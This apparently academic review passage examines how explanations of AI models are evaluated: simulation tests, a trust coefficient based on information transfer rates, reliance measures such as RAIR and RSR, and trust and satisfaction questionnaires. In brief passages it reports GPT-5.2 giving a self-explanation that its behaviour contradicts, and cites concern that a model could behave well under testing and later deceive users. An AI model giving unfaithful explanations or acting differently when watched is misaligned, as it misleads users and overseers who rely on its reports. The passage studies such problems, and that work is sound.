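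On harder tasks, the link between speed and ability can reverse. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* reports that people with higher intelligence scores were faster only on simple tests and took longer to reach correct solutions on difficult problems. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) similarly associated longer completion times with better predictions of a classifier's output. But taking longer doesn't prove that someone thought the problem through. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) timed 391 people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three problems with tempting wrong answers, and found only a weak correlation between time and accuracy.

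Speed is an even weaker guide to intuition in the sense of feeling that one sees why a model made its decision. In an experiment in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, people felt more certain of answers that came to them sooner, but the correlation between time and certainty averaged only −0.17. Timing people therefore reveals little about whether an explanation gave them that feeling.

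Speed could still be reasonable evidence under some conditions. Accuracy should hold steady or improve as people get faster, as it did in 2019, which shows that they aren't simply answering less carefully. Pure guessing wouldn't produce a high rate, since random answers convey zero bits at any speed. But the 2019 design couldn't rule out that people were faster because they were familiar with film reviews. If people first practised predicting the classifier's outputs with explanations, then predicted new outputs faster and more accurately without any highlights, experience with the model would be a much more plausible reason for their speed.

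### Simulation tests

The simulation test avoids much of this by asking people directly what the model will do. Hase and Bansal were the first to combine separate test items, a baseline without explanations and equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs. In their forward test, participants studied 16 inputs with the true labels and the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the model's outputs for altered inputs before and after seeing explanations for the original inputs. Half of the alterations changed the output.

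Few of the five methods helped. LIME raised accuracy on tables of personal data, and explanations that compared an input with a similar known example raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 ± 8.6 percentage points. These were the only two of twenty comparisons to reach p < 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one. Participants in the forward test also saw the examples a second time when they got the explanations, and no group saw them again without explanations, so the test cannot separate the two effects. The extra practice does not seem to have mattered much, as accuracy fell slightly in the forward test for three of the five methods.

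Participants rated how well explanations showed "why the system thought what it did", but these ratings predicted success no better on tables than on film reviews. On tables, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction, which gives no reason to use ratings instead of the test.

A simulation test can also show where an explanation fails. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive but switched to negative after an algorithm replaced three words. Only 7 of 13 responses predicted the switch. LIME had given every word it listed a weight below 0.04, on top of a baseline of 0.91, so nothing in its explanation indicated that replacing three words could change the label. No reviewer would write the altered sentence, which describes a "teary" film "vibrant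 with devoid events", or many of the other altered reviews.

Other researchers separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of the task by looking at the model's mistakes. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) showed crowdworkers only images that a classifier had got wrong, such as a bathroom without a curtain that it had labelled "shower curtain", and asked them to guess the incorrect label it had given. Visual explanations made their guesses less accurate. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of bird identification, scores each answer separately against the true species and the model's choice, because a person can name the bird correctly and still fail to predict the model's error.

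### Explanations that language models give of themselves

Recent simulation tests often examine language models, which can explain their answers in words. These self-explanations may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, so it is unclear whether they help people predict the model. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with 28 student volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. Each participant saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer to it and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. Later they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Hong and Roth explicitly told participants to predict the model's answer, not give their own, which removes the ambiguity of the 2019 task.

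Participants became much more confident with explanations, going from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but hardly more accurate.

| Type of follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Original with an assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Original with facts added | 76% | 82% |
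| Original with the key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Original with "all", "some" or a similar word changed | 82% | 84% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Each type has 100 predictions per condition, so the overall gain is about 15 correct answers in 700, which chance could easily produce. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but their human data support this only weakly. Participants' written reasons show that an explanation can help or mislead. Some people found a criterion in the explanation and applied it to the follow-up, while others were misled by a persuasive detail. One participant read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that it would call police work dangerous.

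The row with a reversed assumption also shows why it matters that mutual information ignores direction. Accuracy there rose from 36% to 40%, still below chance. If yes and no were equally common and people erred equally in both directions, mutual information would have fallen from 0.057 to 0.029 bits, and an evaluator using the information transfer rate would have concluded that the explanations did harm.

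Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, which appeared to benefit far more than people did. Explanations raised the weaker model's average accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. Much of this gain comes from the scoring, because the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people always had to choose. When the weaker model judged follow-ups with a reversed assumption, GPT-4's step-by-step explanations raised its overall accuracy from 34% to 65%, mainly by making it guess more often. Its accuracy when it did guess barely changed, from 83% to 84%.

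Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a clearer benefit with newer models, although they also used models as predictors and tested no people. They took descriptions of patients, employees and others from real datasets and paired each with a similar case that differed in one or two features. Five models predicted how the model under study would answer on the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. Because a predictor that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

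$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. The same formula gives about 5% for Hong and Roth's human participants. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but it remains unclear whether people can use the information that models extract from these explanations.

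Depending on the model, 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. The explanation sounds reasonable, and only the second case shows that GPT-5.2 was not following that principle.

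### Whether prediction is understanding

Prediction's ability to expose a false explanation is a good argument for using it as the test of understanding. Predictions are also easy to check, and most people who want to understand a model want to know what it will do next. Mayne and colleagues hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model behaves on related inputs. An earlier version of this view comes from the philosophers of science Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who argued in 1948 that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure because both derive an event from general laws and particular conditions.

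Later philosophers answered with cases in which people can predict something without being able to explain it. A falling barometer allows people to predict a storm but does not explain it. Someone who has watched barometers all her life may forecast well by rote and know nothing about air pressure. Participants in simulation tests can likewise predict a model's answers without understanding the model. Many of Hong and Roth's participants noticed when a follow-up almost repeated the original question, and predicted the same answer again. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, report that language models standing in for people scored above 70% on several datasets when they knew only the task and the names of the classes, although giving the true label every time would have scored 50%. They had seen none of the behaviour of the model they were predicting,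 so they apparently matched many of its errors because they tended to make the same ones.

People can also understand a mechanism without being able to predict its results. *Perceived System Predictability* gives the example of a die, which a person may understand completely without knowing how it will land. In its experiment, participants were less accurate at predicting classifiers whose word scores included random noise. An evaluator who compared participants' scores would therefore be measuring the classifiers' randomness as well as people's understanding. Time pressure also makes prediction harder for people who understand the mechanism. The programmer who built the film-review classifier knows exactly how it turns words into a label, but she can't add up the weights of a hundred words in her head in seven seconds. Her information transfer rate might be no higher than that of a worker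 who has never heard of the classifier.

Better test questions can meet some of these objections. The philosopher James Woodward ties explanation to the ability to say what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who understands barometers knows that pushing the needle down by hand will not bring a storm, while someone who forecasts by rote may not. The film-review classifier allows a similar test. Because it ignores word order, it must give "The acting is good, not bad" and "The acting is bad, not good" the same label. Someone who knows how the classifier works will predict this, while someone who judges by meaning will expect the labels to differ. If evaluators asked for predictions on such pairs with no time limit, the programmer would get full marks. In the 2019 task, which asked for the true label, her knowledge would be irrelevant or even a source of error.

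Questions about a model's outputs can't cover everything people mean by understanding, because two models can give the same outputs on every tested input and compute them differently. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the distance between what models do and what people know about how they do it the "interpretability gap". They consider it dangerous because a model could behave well under testing and still deceive its users later. Researchers can directly test whether people know how a model reaches its outputs. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read reasoning written by language models and tried to identify which parts of the text depended causally on which others. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and none reached 50%. Even when a large majority agreed on an answer, it was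 correct only 40% of the time.

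## Testing whether a ratio of rates measures trust

Someone who can predict a model's output may still follow it too readily, or ignore it when it is right. Schmidt and Biessmann therefore decided against treating a high information transfer rate as a sign of trust, because the rate takes no account of whether the model's predictions are correct. To detect when people follow a model into its mistakes, they propose a trust coefficient, which divides the rate computed against the model's predictions by the rate computed against the true labels:

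$$\bar{T}=\frac{\mathrm{ITR}_{\text{model}}}{\mathrm{ITR}_{\text{truth}}}$$

On their reading, a value above 1 means that people lean too far towards the model's predictions, and a value below 1 means that people rely more on their own judgement. The 2019 experiments gave these values:

| Task | Random highlights | Plain text | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.673 | 0.946 | 0.956 | 0.959 |
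| IMDb | not tested | 0.713 | 0.961 | 1.215 |

Schmidt and Biessmann conclude that workers who saw COVAR highlights on film reviews trusted the classifier too much, but they give no margins of error. If the roughly 3,000 answers in each film-review condition were independent, each ratio would have a margin of about ±0.1. COVAR's ratio would still be above 1, but LIME's would be indistinguishable from 1.

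### Time cancels out

The coefficient is supposed to be low when people are sceptical and take longer over cases that the model gets wrong. Schmidt and Biessmann write that it captures "how much time is spent for decision making". It doesn't, because both rates divide by the same average response time *t*. With *Y* for the true labels:

$$\bar{T}=\frac{I(H;M)/t}{I(H;Y)/t}=\frac{I(H;M)}{I(H;Y)}$$

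The published figures confirm this. For COVAR on film reviews, dividing the rates (0.072 by 0.060) and dividing the bits per answer (0.48 by 0.40) both give 1.20, which matches the published 1.215 apart from rounding. The check also works for the other five conditions with published rates. If the workers had given the same answers at half the speed, both rates would have halved and the coefficient would have stayed the same.

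Response time would affect the ratio somewhat if an evaluator averaged each person's rate before dividing, because faster people would then count for more. The ratio still wouldn't show whether people hesitated over the model's mistakes. Comparing response times on the model's right and wrong predictions would show this, but the 2019 results don't include that comparison.

### What a value above 1 shows

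Workers and the classifier both try to find the correct label. Suppose this is the only link between their answers, so that once the correct label is known, the classifier's output gives no further clue to a worker's answer. The data-processing inequality then guarantees that I(H;M) is no larger than I(H;Y), so the coefficient can't exceed 1. A value of 1.215 is therefore evidence that workers' answers were tied to the classifier's through something other than the correct label.

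That tie may not reflect trust, because workers and the classifier are given the same reviews, and a review that opens with praise and ends in contempt can lead both to the same mistake. When the classifier is wrong on a task with two labels, a worker either gives the right label and disagrees with it, or makes the same mistake and agrees with it. Accuracy minus agreement is therefore the share of reviews where only the classifier was wrong, minus the share where both were wrong. These two shares add up to the classifier's error rate, about 13%.

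With plain text (78% accuracy, about 74% agreement), workers were right on 8.5% of reviews where the classifier was wrong, and both were wrong on another 4.5%. The workers therefore repeated about 35% of the classifier's mistakes. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have repeated only 22%, their overall error rate. These workers saw no highlights, so the difference probably arose because some reviews were misleading. With COVAR highlights (84.5% accuracy, about 88% agreement), workers repeated about 63% of the classifier's mistakes, compared with the 15.5% expected if the errors were unrelated. These figures are rough because the agreement rates are estimates. But workers were assigned to versions at random, so the highlights must have caused most of the increase.

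### Why 1 is not perfect calibration

Miller reads a coefficient of 1 as "perfectly calibrated trust". On a balanced two-label task where people err equally in both directions, the coefficient equals 1 when accuracy equals agreement. By the arithmetic above, that happens when a person gets half of the classifier's mistakes right. That person does no better than chance when the classifier is wrong, so their trust is not well calibrated.

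A person who labels every film review correctly accepts all of the classifier's correct outputs and rejects all of its wrong ones. If the classifier is 87% accurate, her answers carry 0.44 bits about its outputs and 1 bit about the truth, so her coefficient is 0.44, which looks like distrust. A person who always copies the classifier gives answers that carry 1 bit about its outputs and 0.44 bits about the truth, so he scores 2.26. With a 99% accurate classifier, the same two people would score 0.92 and 1.09. An evaluator therefore can't compare coefficients between classifiers, and needs to know a classifier's accuracy to judge how serious a value of 1.05 is.

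Because the coefficient is based on mutual information, it also can't distinguish consistent agreement from consistent disagreement. Someone who distrusts the classifier so much that she always gives the opposite label scores 2.26, the same as the copier.

The coefficient has a value even when there is nothing to trust. The workers with plain text saw no explanation and did not know that a classifier existed, yet their coefficients were 0.713 and 0.946. Random highlights lowered the value for books to 0.673, although random words can't have made workers more sceptical of a model they couldn't see. The 0.673 is also puzzling because, if random highlights lowered the rate against the model's predictions by only 4.5%, as reported, it implies a rate of about 0.22 bits per second against the true labels, which is higher than with COVAR. The random highlights came from a separate experiment, which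 may have had a different baseline.

### Trust requires risk

If trust is an attitude, a measure of it has to involve something that people can have an attitude towards. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines a person as trusting a model to uphold a contract if she believes that it can do so and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. The contract can be any behaviour that people expect of the model, such as scoring loan applicants correctly or not discriminating by race. A loan officer who uses such scores is vulnerable because an applicant with a wrong score may default. To trust the model, she must see that outcome as possible and undesirable, because trust requires perceived risk.

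The Mechanical Turk workers met neither condition, because they had never heard of the classifier and so could not believe anything about it or knowingly accept a risk from it. Jacovi and colleagues also doubt that trust arises when people can easily do a task alone. They suggest a rough threshold of 774 tokens (words or pieces of words), which take a few minutes to read, but the film reviews in the 2019 study had at most 1,000 characters. Schmidt and Biessmann can use "trust" more loosely, to mean a bias towards a model's predictions, but a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors trust a system would learn little from a coefficient defined that way.

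Trust can also have the wrong cause. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if it comes from the model's ability to do what users trust it to do, and unwarranted otherwise. Suppose a company with a large budget builds an accurate model and an attractive interface. If users trust the model because of the interface, their trust is unwarranted even though the model is good, and they would still trust it if it got worse. One way to test this is to measure trust before and after making the model better or worse. The more trust rises and falls with the model's quality, the more of it is warranted.

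The trust coefficient can't serve as the measure in this test. If an evaluator secretly reduces a classifier's accuracy from 87% to 70% and a worker goes on copying it exactly as before, her coefficient rises from 2.26 to 8.4 because her answers now carry less information about the truth.

### Agreement is not reliance

Miller, one of the authors of that definition, turned it into requirements for experiments on explanations:

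- **Task performance.** Participants do a task with a measurable outcome. The 2019 experiments satisfy this.
- **Risk.** Participants can lose something through misplaced trust or distrust, and know it. In a laboratory, a bonus for good answers can create a small risk. Schmidt and Biessmann mention no such bonus.
- **Reliance.** Participants can choose whether to rely on the machine. The 2019 workers had no such choice. This requirement applies to trust that people demonstrate through action, not to trust that they report.
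- **Manipulated trustworthiness.** The researchers vary how good the machine is and know by how much. Miller credits the 2019 design with doing this at the level of single cases, since the true labels identify the classifier's mistakes.

His main objection is that the coefficient measures agreement rather than reliance. Two people who independently call a review positive agree, but neither has relied on the other. To fix this, he proposes that participants first get to know the model and its explanations. They then see new cases without the model's output or an explanation, and for each one they either answer themselves or let the model answer. They could win or lose a bonus on each case, so letting the model answer is an act of trust.

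This can be combined with the test for warranted trust. Suppose one group hands over 70 of 100 reviews to an accurate classifier, and another hands over 65 to a version with random errors added. The explanations have barely helped people tell a good model from a bad one. If the second group hands over only 20, the explanations may have helped a great deal, but researchers would need a group without explanations to see how much people would have noticed anyway.

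The repaired design captures trust, as Jacovi and colleagues define it, much better than the coefficient does. But because people choose before they see the model's answer, the design can't show whether they would recognize a particular bad answer. A doctor who reads a recommendation before deciding needs to be able to recognize a bad one.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

To find out whether advice changed someone's mind, researchers need to know what that person thought before receiving it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) ask people to answer, show them the AI's advice, and then let them revise. The measures use only cases where the first answer differs from the advice, because when the two match, researchers can't infer reliance from the final answer, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out.

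Schemmer and colleagues calculate two proportions. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the proportion of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI gives them the right one. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the proportion of right first answers that they keep when the AI gives them a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{RAIR}=\frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to correct advice}}{\text{wrong first answers that met correct advice}}$$

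$$\mathrm{RSR}=\frac{\text{right first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

Both would be 1 for a person who always knew when to listen. Over-reliance and under-reliance count the corresponding failures. In a review of such measures, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, divide both by the number of initial disagreements:

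$$\text{Over-reliance}=\frac{\text{right first answers changed to wrong advice}}{\text{all initial disagreements}}$$

$$\text{Under-reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong first answers kept despite correct advice}}{\text{all initial disagreements}}$$

Suppose Ana and Beth each label 100 film reviews with advice from an AI that gets 80 of them right, and neither changes an answer that matches the AI's.

| | Ana | Beth |
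|---|---|---|
| Both she and the AI right at first | 55 | 55 |
| Both wrong at first | 5 | 11 |
| She was wrong, the AI right | 25 | 25 |
| – of these, she switched | 15 | 15 |
| She was right, the AI wrong | 15 | 9 |
| – of these, she kept her answer | 9 | 9 |
| **RAIR** | 15/25 = 60% | 15/25 = 60% |
| **RSR** | 9/15 = 60% | 9/9 = 100% |
| **Over-reliance** | 6/40 = 15% | 0/34 = 0% |
| **Under-reliance** | 10/40 = 25% | 10/34 = 29% |
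| Final accuracy | 79% | 79% |
| Final agreement with the AI | 81% | 81% |
| Trust coefficient | 1.15 | 1.15 |

The coefficients, which assume balanced labels and errors, are identical for both women and would count as over-trust. But only Ana gave up right answers for the AI's wrong ones. Beth reached all 11 of the wrong answers she shared with the AI on her own. A researcher who saw only the final answers could not tell the two women apart. Simpler counts don't solve this either. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines a switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which a person adopts the AI's answer. Ana's is 53% and Beth's is 44%, but neither figure shows how many of the switches were correct. Both women also end up one point below the AI's own accuracy, because each wrongly rejected its advice ten times and rightly rejected it nine times.

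Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone got advice from a classifier, and about half also saw LIME highlights. The researchers chose the 16 reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Highlights raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05), while RSR went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). Trust ratings barely changed, from 4.45 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale. The researchers infer that highlights did more than make people follow advice more often, because that alone would have lowered RSR significantly. The data don't establish this, since they are also compatible with a fall in RSR of about ten points.

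Other experiments have found a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given examples as explanations had higher RAIR than people shown feature importances, but lower RSR than people given no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations in words raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them (p = 0.515). Explanations seem to have made people follow the advice somewhat more often whether or not it was right, which improves the overall score when most of the advice is right. An evaluator who saw only that score might wrongly conclude that people had become better at spotting mistakes.

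The two-step procedure may itself change how much people rely on the AI. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already committed to an answer may cling to it, which could explain the low RAIR in their experiment. Committing first may also reduce over-reliance. A doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis before forming her own might therefore rely on it more than she would in a two-step experiment.

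### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations so often fail to help people reject bad advice because most of them don't let people check the answer. A path drawn through a maze proves that the maze has a solution, but highlighting words in a film review doesn't prove that an AI has classified the review correctly. In their example, the AI labels a review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Only five of the 29 results they tabulate clearly show explanations helping a person and an AI together to outperform either alone, and in all five the explanation made the answer easier to verify.

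They also question whether the outcome of a single case can show that reliance was inappropriate. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and follows the AI, her choice is sensible even when the AI turns out to be wrong, but it lowers her RSR if her first answer was right. The problem is worse when outcomes are partly random. Two loan applicants may look identical and get the same prediction, yet one repays and the other defaults, so following the AI counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other.

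Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means following the AI when, given what one knows at the time, one can expect it to do better than oneself. This is fairer to the person but harder to measure, because the evaluator has to estimate how accurate the person and the AI would each be on this kind of case and decide what information the person should have used. RAIR and RSR can be calculated from only the answers and the true labels. They are most informative when people could have spotted the AI's mistakes.

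Good reliance doesn't guarantee good results either. In another of their examples, Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%, and both can always tell when an AI with 10% accuracy is right. They follow it whenever it is right and otherwise answer for themselves. Both rely on it almost perfectly, but Avery ends up being right 82% of the time and Blake 55%.

### What researchers measure in practice

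Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and 22 of 729 search results met their criteria. In 20 of these studies, people answered before they saw the AI's advice. Accuracy was reported in 16 studies, over-reliance in 13, RAIR in 10, RSR in 9 and under-reliance in 8. The metrics they list do not include the trust coefficient.

The studies define the terms differently. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which counts anyone whose final answer matches wrong advice as over-relying. By that standard, Ana and Beth each over-relied on 11 of the AI's 20 mistakes, so the measure, like the trust coefficient, does not capture Beth's independence. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which leaves out cases where the first answer matches the advice. The remaining two assessed whether the AI's influence on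 people was beneficial or harmful. Over-reliance rates from different studies may therefore not be comparable, even if the tasks are similar.

Most of the evidence also comes from settings unlike a court or a hospital. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were laypeople or crowdworkers, and seven used a simulated AI. Nearly all the tasks had fixed correct answers, which every measure in this section requires. Raees and Papangelis note that text from generative AI often has no single correct version, and that researchers have hardly begun to measure appropriate reliance on it.

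The review argues that trust ratings measure how people perceive a system and do not necessarily show whether they rely on it appropriately. A user may report high trust in a system because it tends to agree with her. The review supports this with argument and examples, not pooled data on how ratings relate to behaviour. Ratings do seem to be related to how often people follow advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance correlated moderately with following the AI's recommendations (r = 0.425). But in the hotel-review experiment, people who reported more trust were more likely both to accept the AI's correct advice and to give up a right answer when its advice was wrong.

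## Asking people whether they understand and trust

The quickest way to find out whether people trust a model, or feel that they understand it, is to ask them one question. But a single misread word can change the whole score, and researchers can't tell from the answers how much of the score is due to chance. Psychologists therefore write several statements about the same quality, ask people how far they agree with each one, and average the answers. Before using the average as a measurement, they look for evidence that the statements belong together and that the score is valid.

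### Building a scale

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) built the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand a system, so the scale largely measures perceived understanding. They collected seven qualities of explanations, such as completeness and sufficient detail, from the psychological literature and wrote nine statements about them. Then 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers judged whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction.

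Hoffman and colleagues summarized these judgements with an index that is 0 when half of the judges endorse a statement and 1 when all of them do. It averaged between 0.43 and 0.60, depending on the group of judges. The recommended minimum is 0.50, so support was moderate, even though "useful but not essential" counted as an endorsement. Many judges had trouble with the statement that an explanation contains irrelevant details, and Hoffman and colleagues dropped it. It was the only statement where agreeing meant being dissatisfied. The remaining eight are all favourable, so a person who agrees with everything out of politeness or haste gets a high score.

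The usual check on whether statements belong together is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* statements, it compares the variances of the answers to each statement with the variance of people's total scores:

$$\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

Suppose four people rate three statements from 1 to 5:

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
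| First person | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Second person | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Third person | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Fourth person | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.5 |

If the answers to the three statements were unrelated, the variance of the totals would be about 2.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 5.5, and alpha would be about 0. Here, people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, so the variance of the totals is much higher, at 14.5. Alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 5.5/14.5) = 0.93. Researchers generally call values above 0.80 good.

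A high alpha shows only that the answers agree with one another. Three rewordings of "I like the yellow highlights" would produce a value close to 1 without measuring understanding. Alpha also depends on who answers and in what setting. Hoffman and colleagues report 0.86 for their scale, apparently based on the judges' opinions of the statements, since they had not yet tried the scale on users. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.75 for the same scale among 196 people fluent in German. For a separate trust scale that they recommend, Hoffman and colleagues inferred good reliability from its resemblance to older scales.

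Evidence of validity has to come from outside the answers, for example from checking whether better explanations get higher scores. Hoffman and colleagues asked eight students and junior researchers to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology. The good explanation of hurricane forecasting described a grid of small regions and the calculations a computer makes at their boundaries. In the bad one, the computer looked up where past hurricanes had gone. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p < .08). An average of 42.75 is impossible on eight statements worth at most five points each, since the maximum is 40. It would fit the nine-statement draft, or it may be a misprint. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but eight people are too few to establish that.

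### What three scales ask

AI researchers most often measure trust with a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. People rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust and five express distrust.

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) developed a much newer scale in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*. It is a questionnaire that scores each of a model's inputs on how well people feel they understand it. A bank that uses a model to assess applicants might tell one that it turned her down because of her low "income" and "character". She knows what income is, but the explanation won't help her if she can't tell what "character" means.

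| Scale | Two of its statements | What its designers want to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Jian trust scale | "I am wary of the system"; "The system is dependable" | Trust in an automated system |
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | "From the explanation, I understand how the [tool] works"; "This explanation […] seems complete" | How well users feel they understand a system after an explanation |
| Feature Understandability Scale | "I know what this feature measures"; "I think that the feature is important for the outcome" | How well people feel they understand an input and why a model would use it |

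Rossberg and colleagues tested their scale much more thoroughly than Hoffman and colleagues tested theirs. Rossberg's team revised the statements after six expert interviews, two small focus groups and a pilot study with 89 people. Then 1,440 people rated inputs such as debt and total cholesterol. The team used half of these people's answers to choose the final statements and the other half to check that the answers had the same structure. The final scale has eight statements for numerical inputs and nine for categorical ones. Both versions have two parts, one on what the input means and one on how it relates to the outcome.

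Even so, the second part seems to measure approval more than understanding. One of its three statements is "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome". Someone who understands exactly what a postcode reveals about mortgage applicants, and objects to its use for that reason, would lower the postcode's understandability score. The focus groups also suggested a statement about knowing how a change in an input would change the outcome, which is close to what a simulation test measures, but the final scales do not include it. Rossberg and colleagues say that the scales measure perceived rather than actual comprehension.

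The Jian scale has a different problem. Its designers found that trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with correlations around −0.95, so they treated all twelve statements as a measure of one quality. Researchers get a single score by reversing the distrust ratings and averaging all twelve. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, checked whether this works for AI. They showed 1,485 people one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. Each person saw one system behave well and the other badly. The bad chatbot said that the sky is brown, and the bad car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian.

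People's answers to the statements differed clearly between good and bad systems. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, while average distrust was 2.31 for the good chatbot and 4.81 for the bad one. Alpha was 0.94 for the trust statements and 0.88 for the distrust statements. But the correlation between trust and distrust was only −0.70, and a statistical model with one underlying quality fitted the answers poorly. A model with two underlying qualities fitted better, though it still missed one of the usual criteria for good fit. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately.

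A single score can hide the difference between a person who neither trusts nor distrusts a chatbot and one who strongly does both. A newcomer with no reason to trust or distrust it might answer 1 to all twelve statements, which averages 3.5 after the reversal. A regular user who trusts the same chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references might answer 7 to all twelve, which averages 4.5. Both averages are near the middle of the scale.

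The split into two qualities could partly come from people misreading negative statements, as they sometimes do. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but think theory justifies the distinction. Their videos also showed an extreme contrast, between a chatbot that knew the colour of the sky and one that didn't, so the scale may not be able to separate two decent interpretability methods.

Researchers often change the wording of a scale, which can change what it measures. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI modify the questionnaires they use, and that few check the new version. The satisfaction scale from Hoffman and colleagues asks whether an explanation "is useful to my goals", but the version in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) asks whether explanations "are useful for the intended goals". To answer the second version, a user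 may have to guess what goals somebody else had in mind.

### Empty explanations

An explanation can satisfy people without telling them anything new. Researchers call such explanations placebic. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared them with informative explanations on a task few people know well, choosing the best age to start claiming US Social Security retirement benefits. People who claim later get larger monthly payments but for fewer years, so the best age depends heavily on how long they live. For couples, it can also depend on the difference between the partners' benefits.

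Shymanski and colleagues divided 189 people into three equal groups. Everyone practised on ten invented cases and saw the best age to file after each answer. The first group got no further help. The second group also read an empty explanation, for example that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The third group read an informative one, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. All three groups then worked through ten new cases without explanations, earned a bonus for accurate answers, and filled in a questionnaire.

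On the new cases, people who had read informative explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average. The average error was 3.05 years after empty explanations and 2.87 years after none. These are the p-values for each pair of groups, where values below .05 count as significant:

| Comparison | Test error | Bonus | Satisfaction with the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative and empty | .0025 | .0075 | .45 |
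| Informative and none | .073 | .036 | .081 |
| Empty and none | .47 | .85 | .61 |

Informative explanations clearly beat empty ones. Their advantage over no explanation is less certain, since it was significant for the bonus but not for the test error. Both measures use the same answers, but the bonus was zero for answers four or more years off, so very large errors affected it less than they affected the test error.

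The questionnaire also asked the two groups that received explanations how satisfied they were with the AI agent that gave the explanations. Their ratings did not differ significantly (p = .84). This does not prove that the ratings were equal, so Shymanski and colleagues also tested whether the two averages were within half a point of each other on the seven-point scale, and found that they were (p = .048). They could not show the same for satisfaction with the practice section, or for ratings of how much the explanations had helped.

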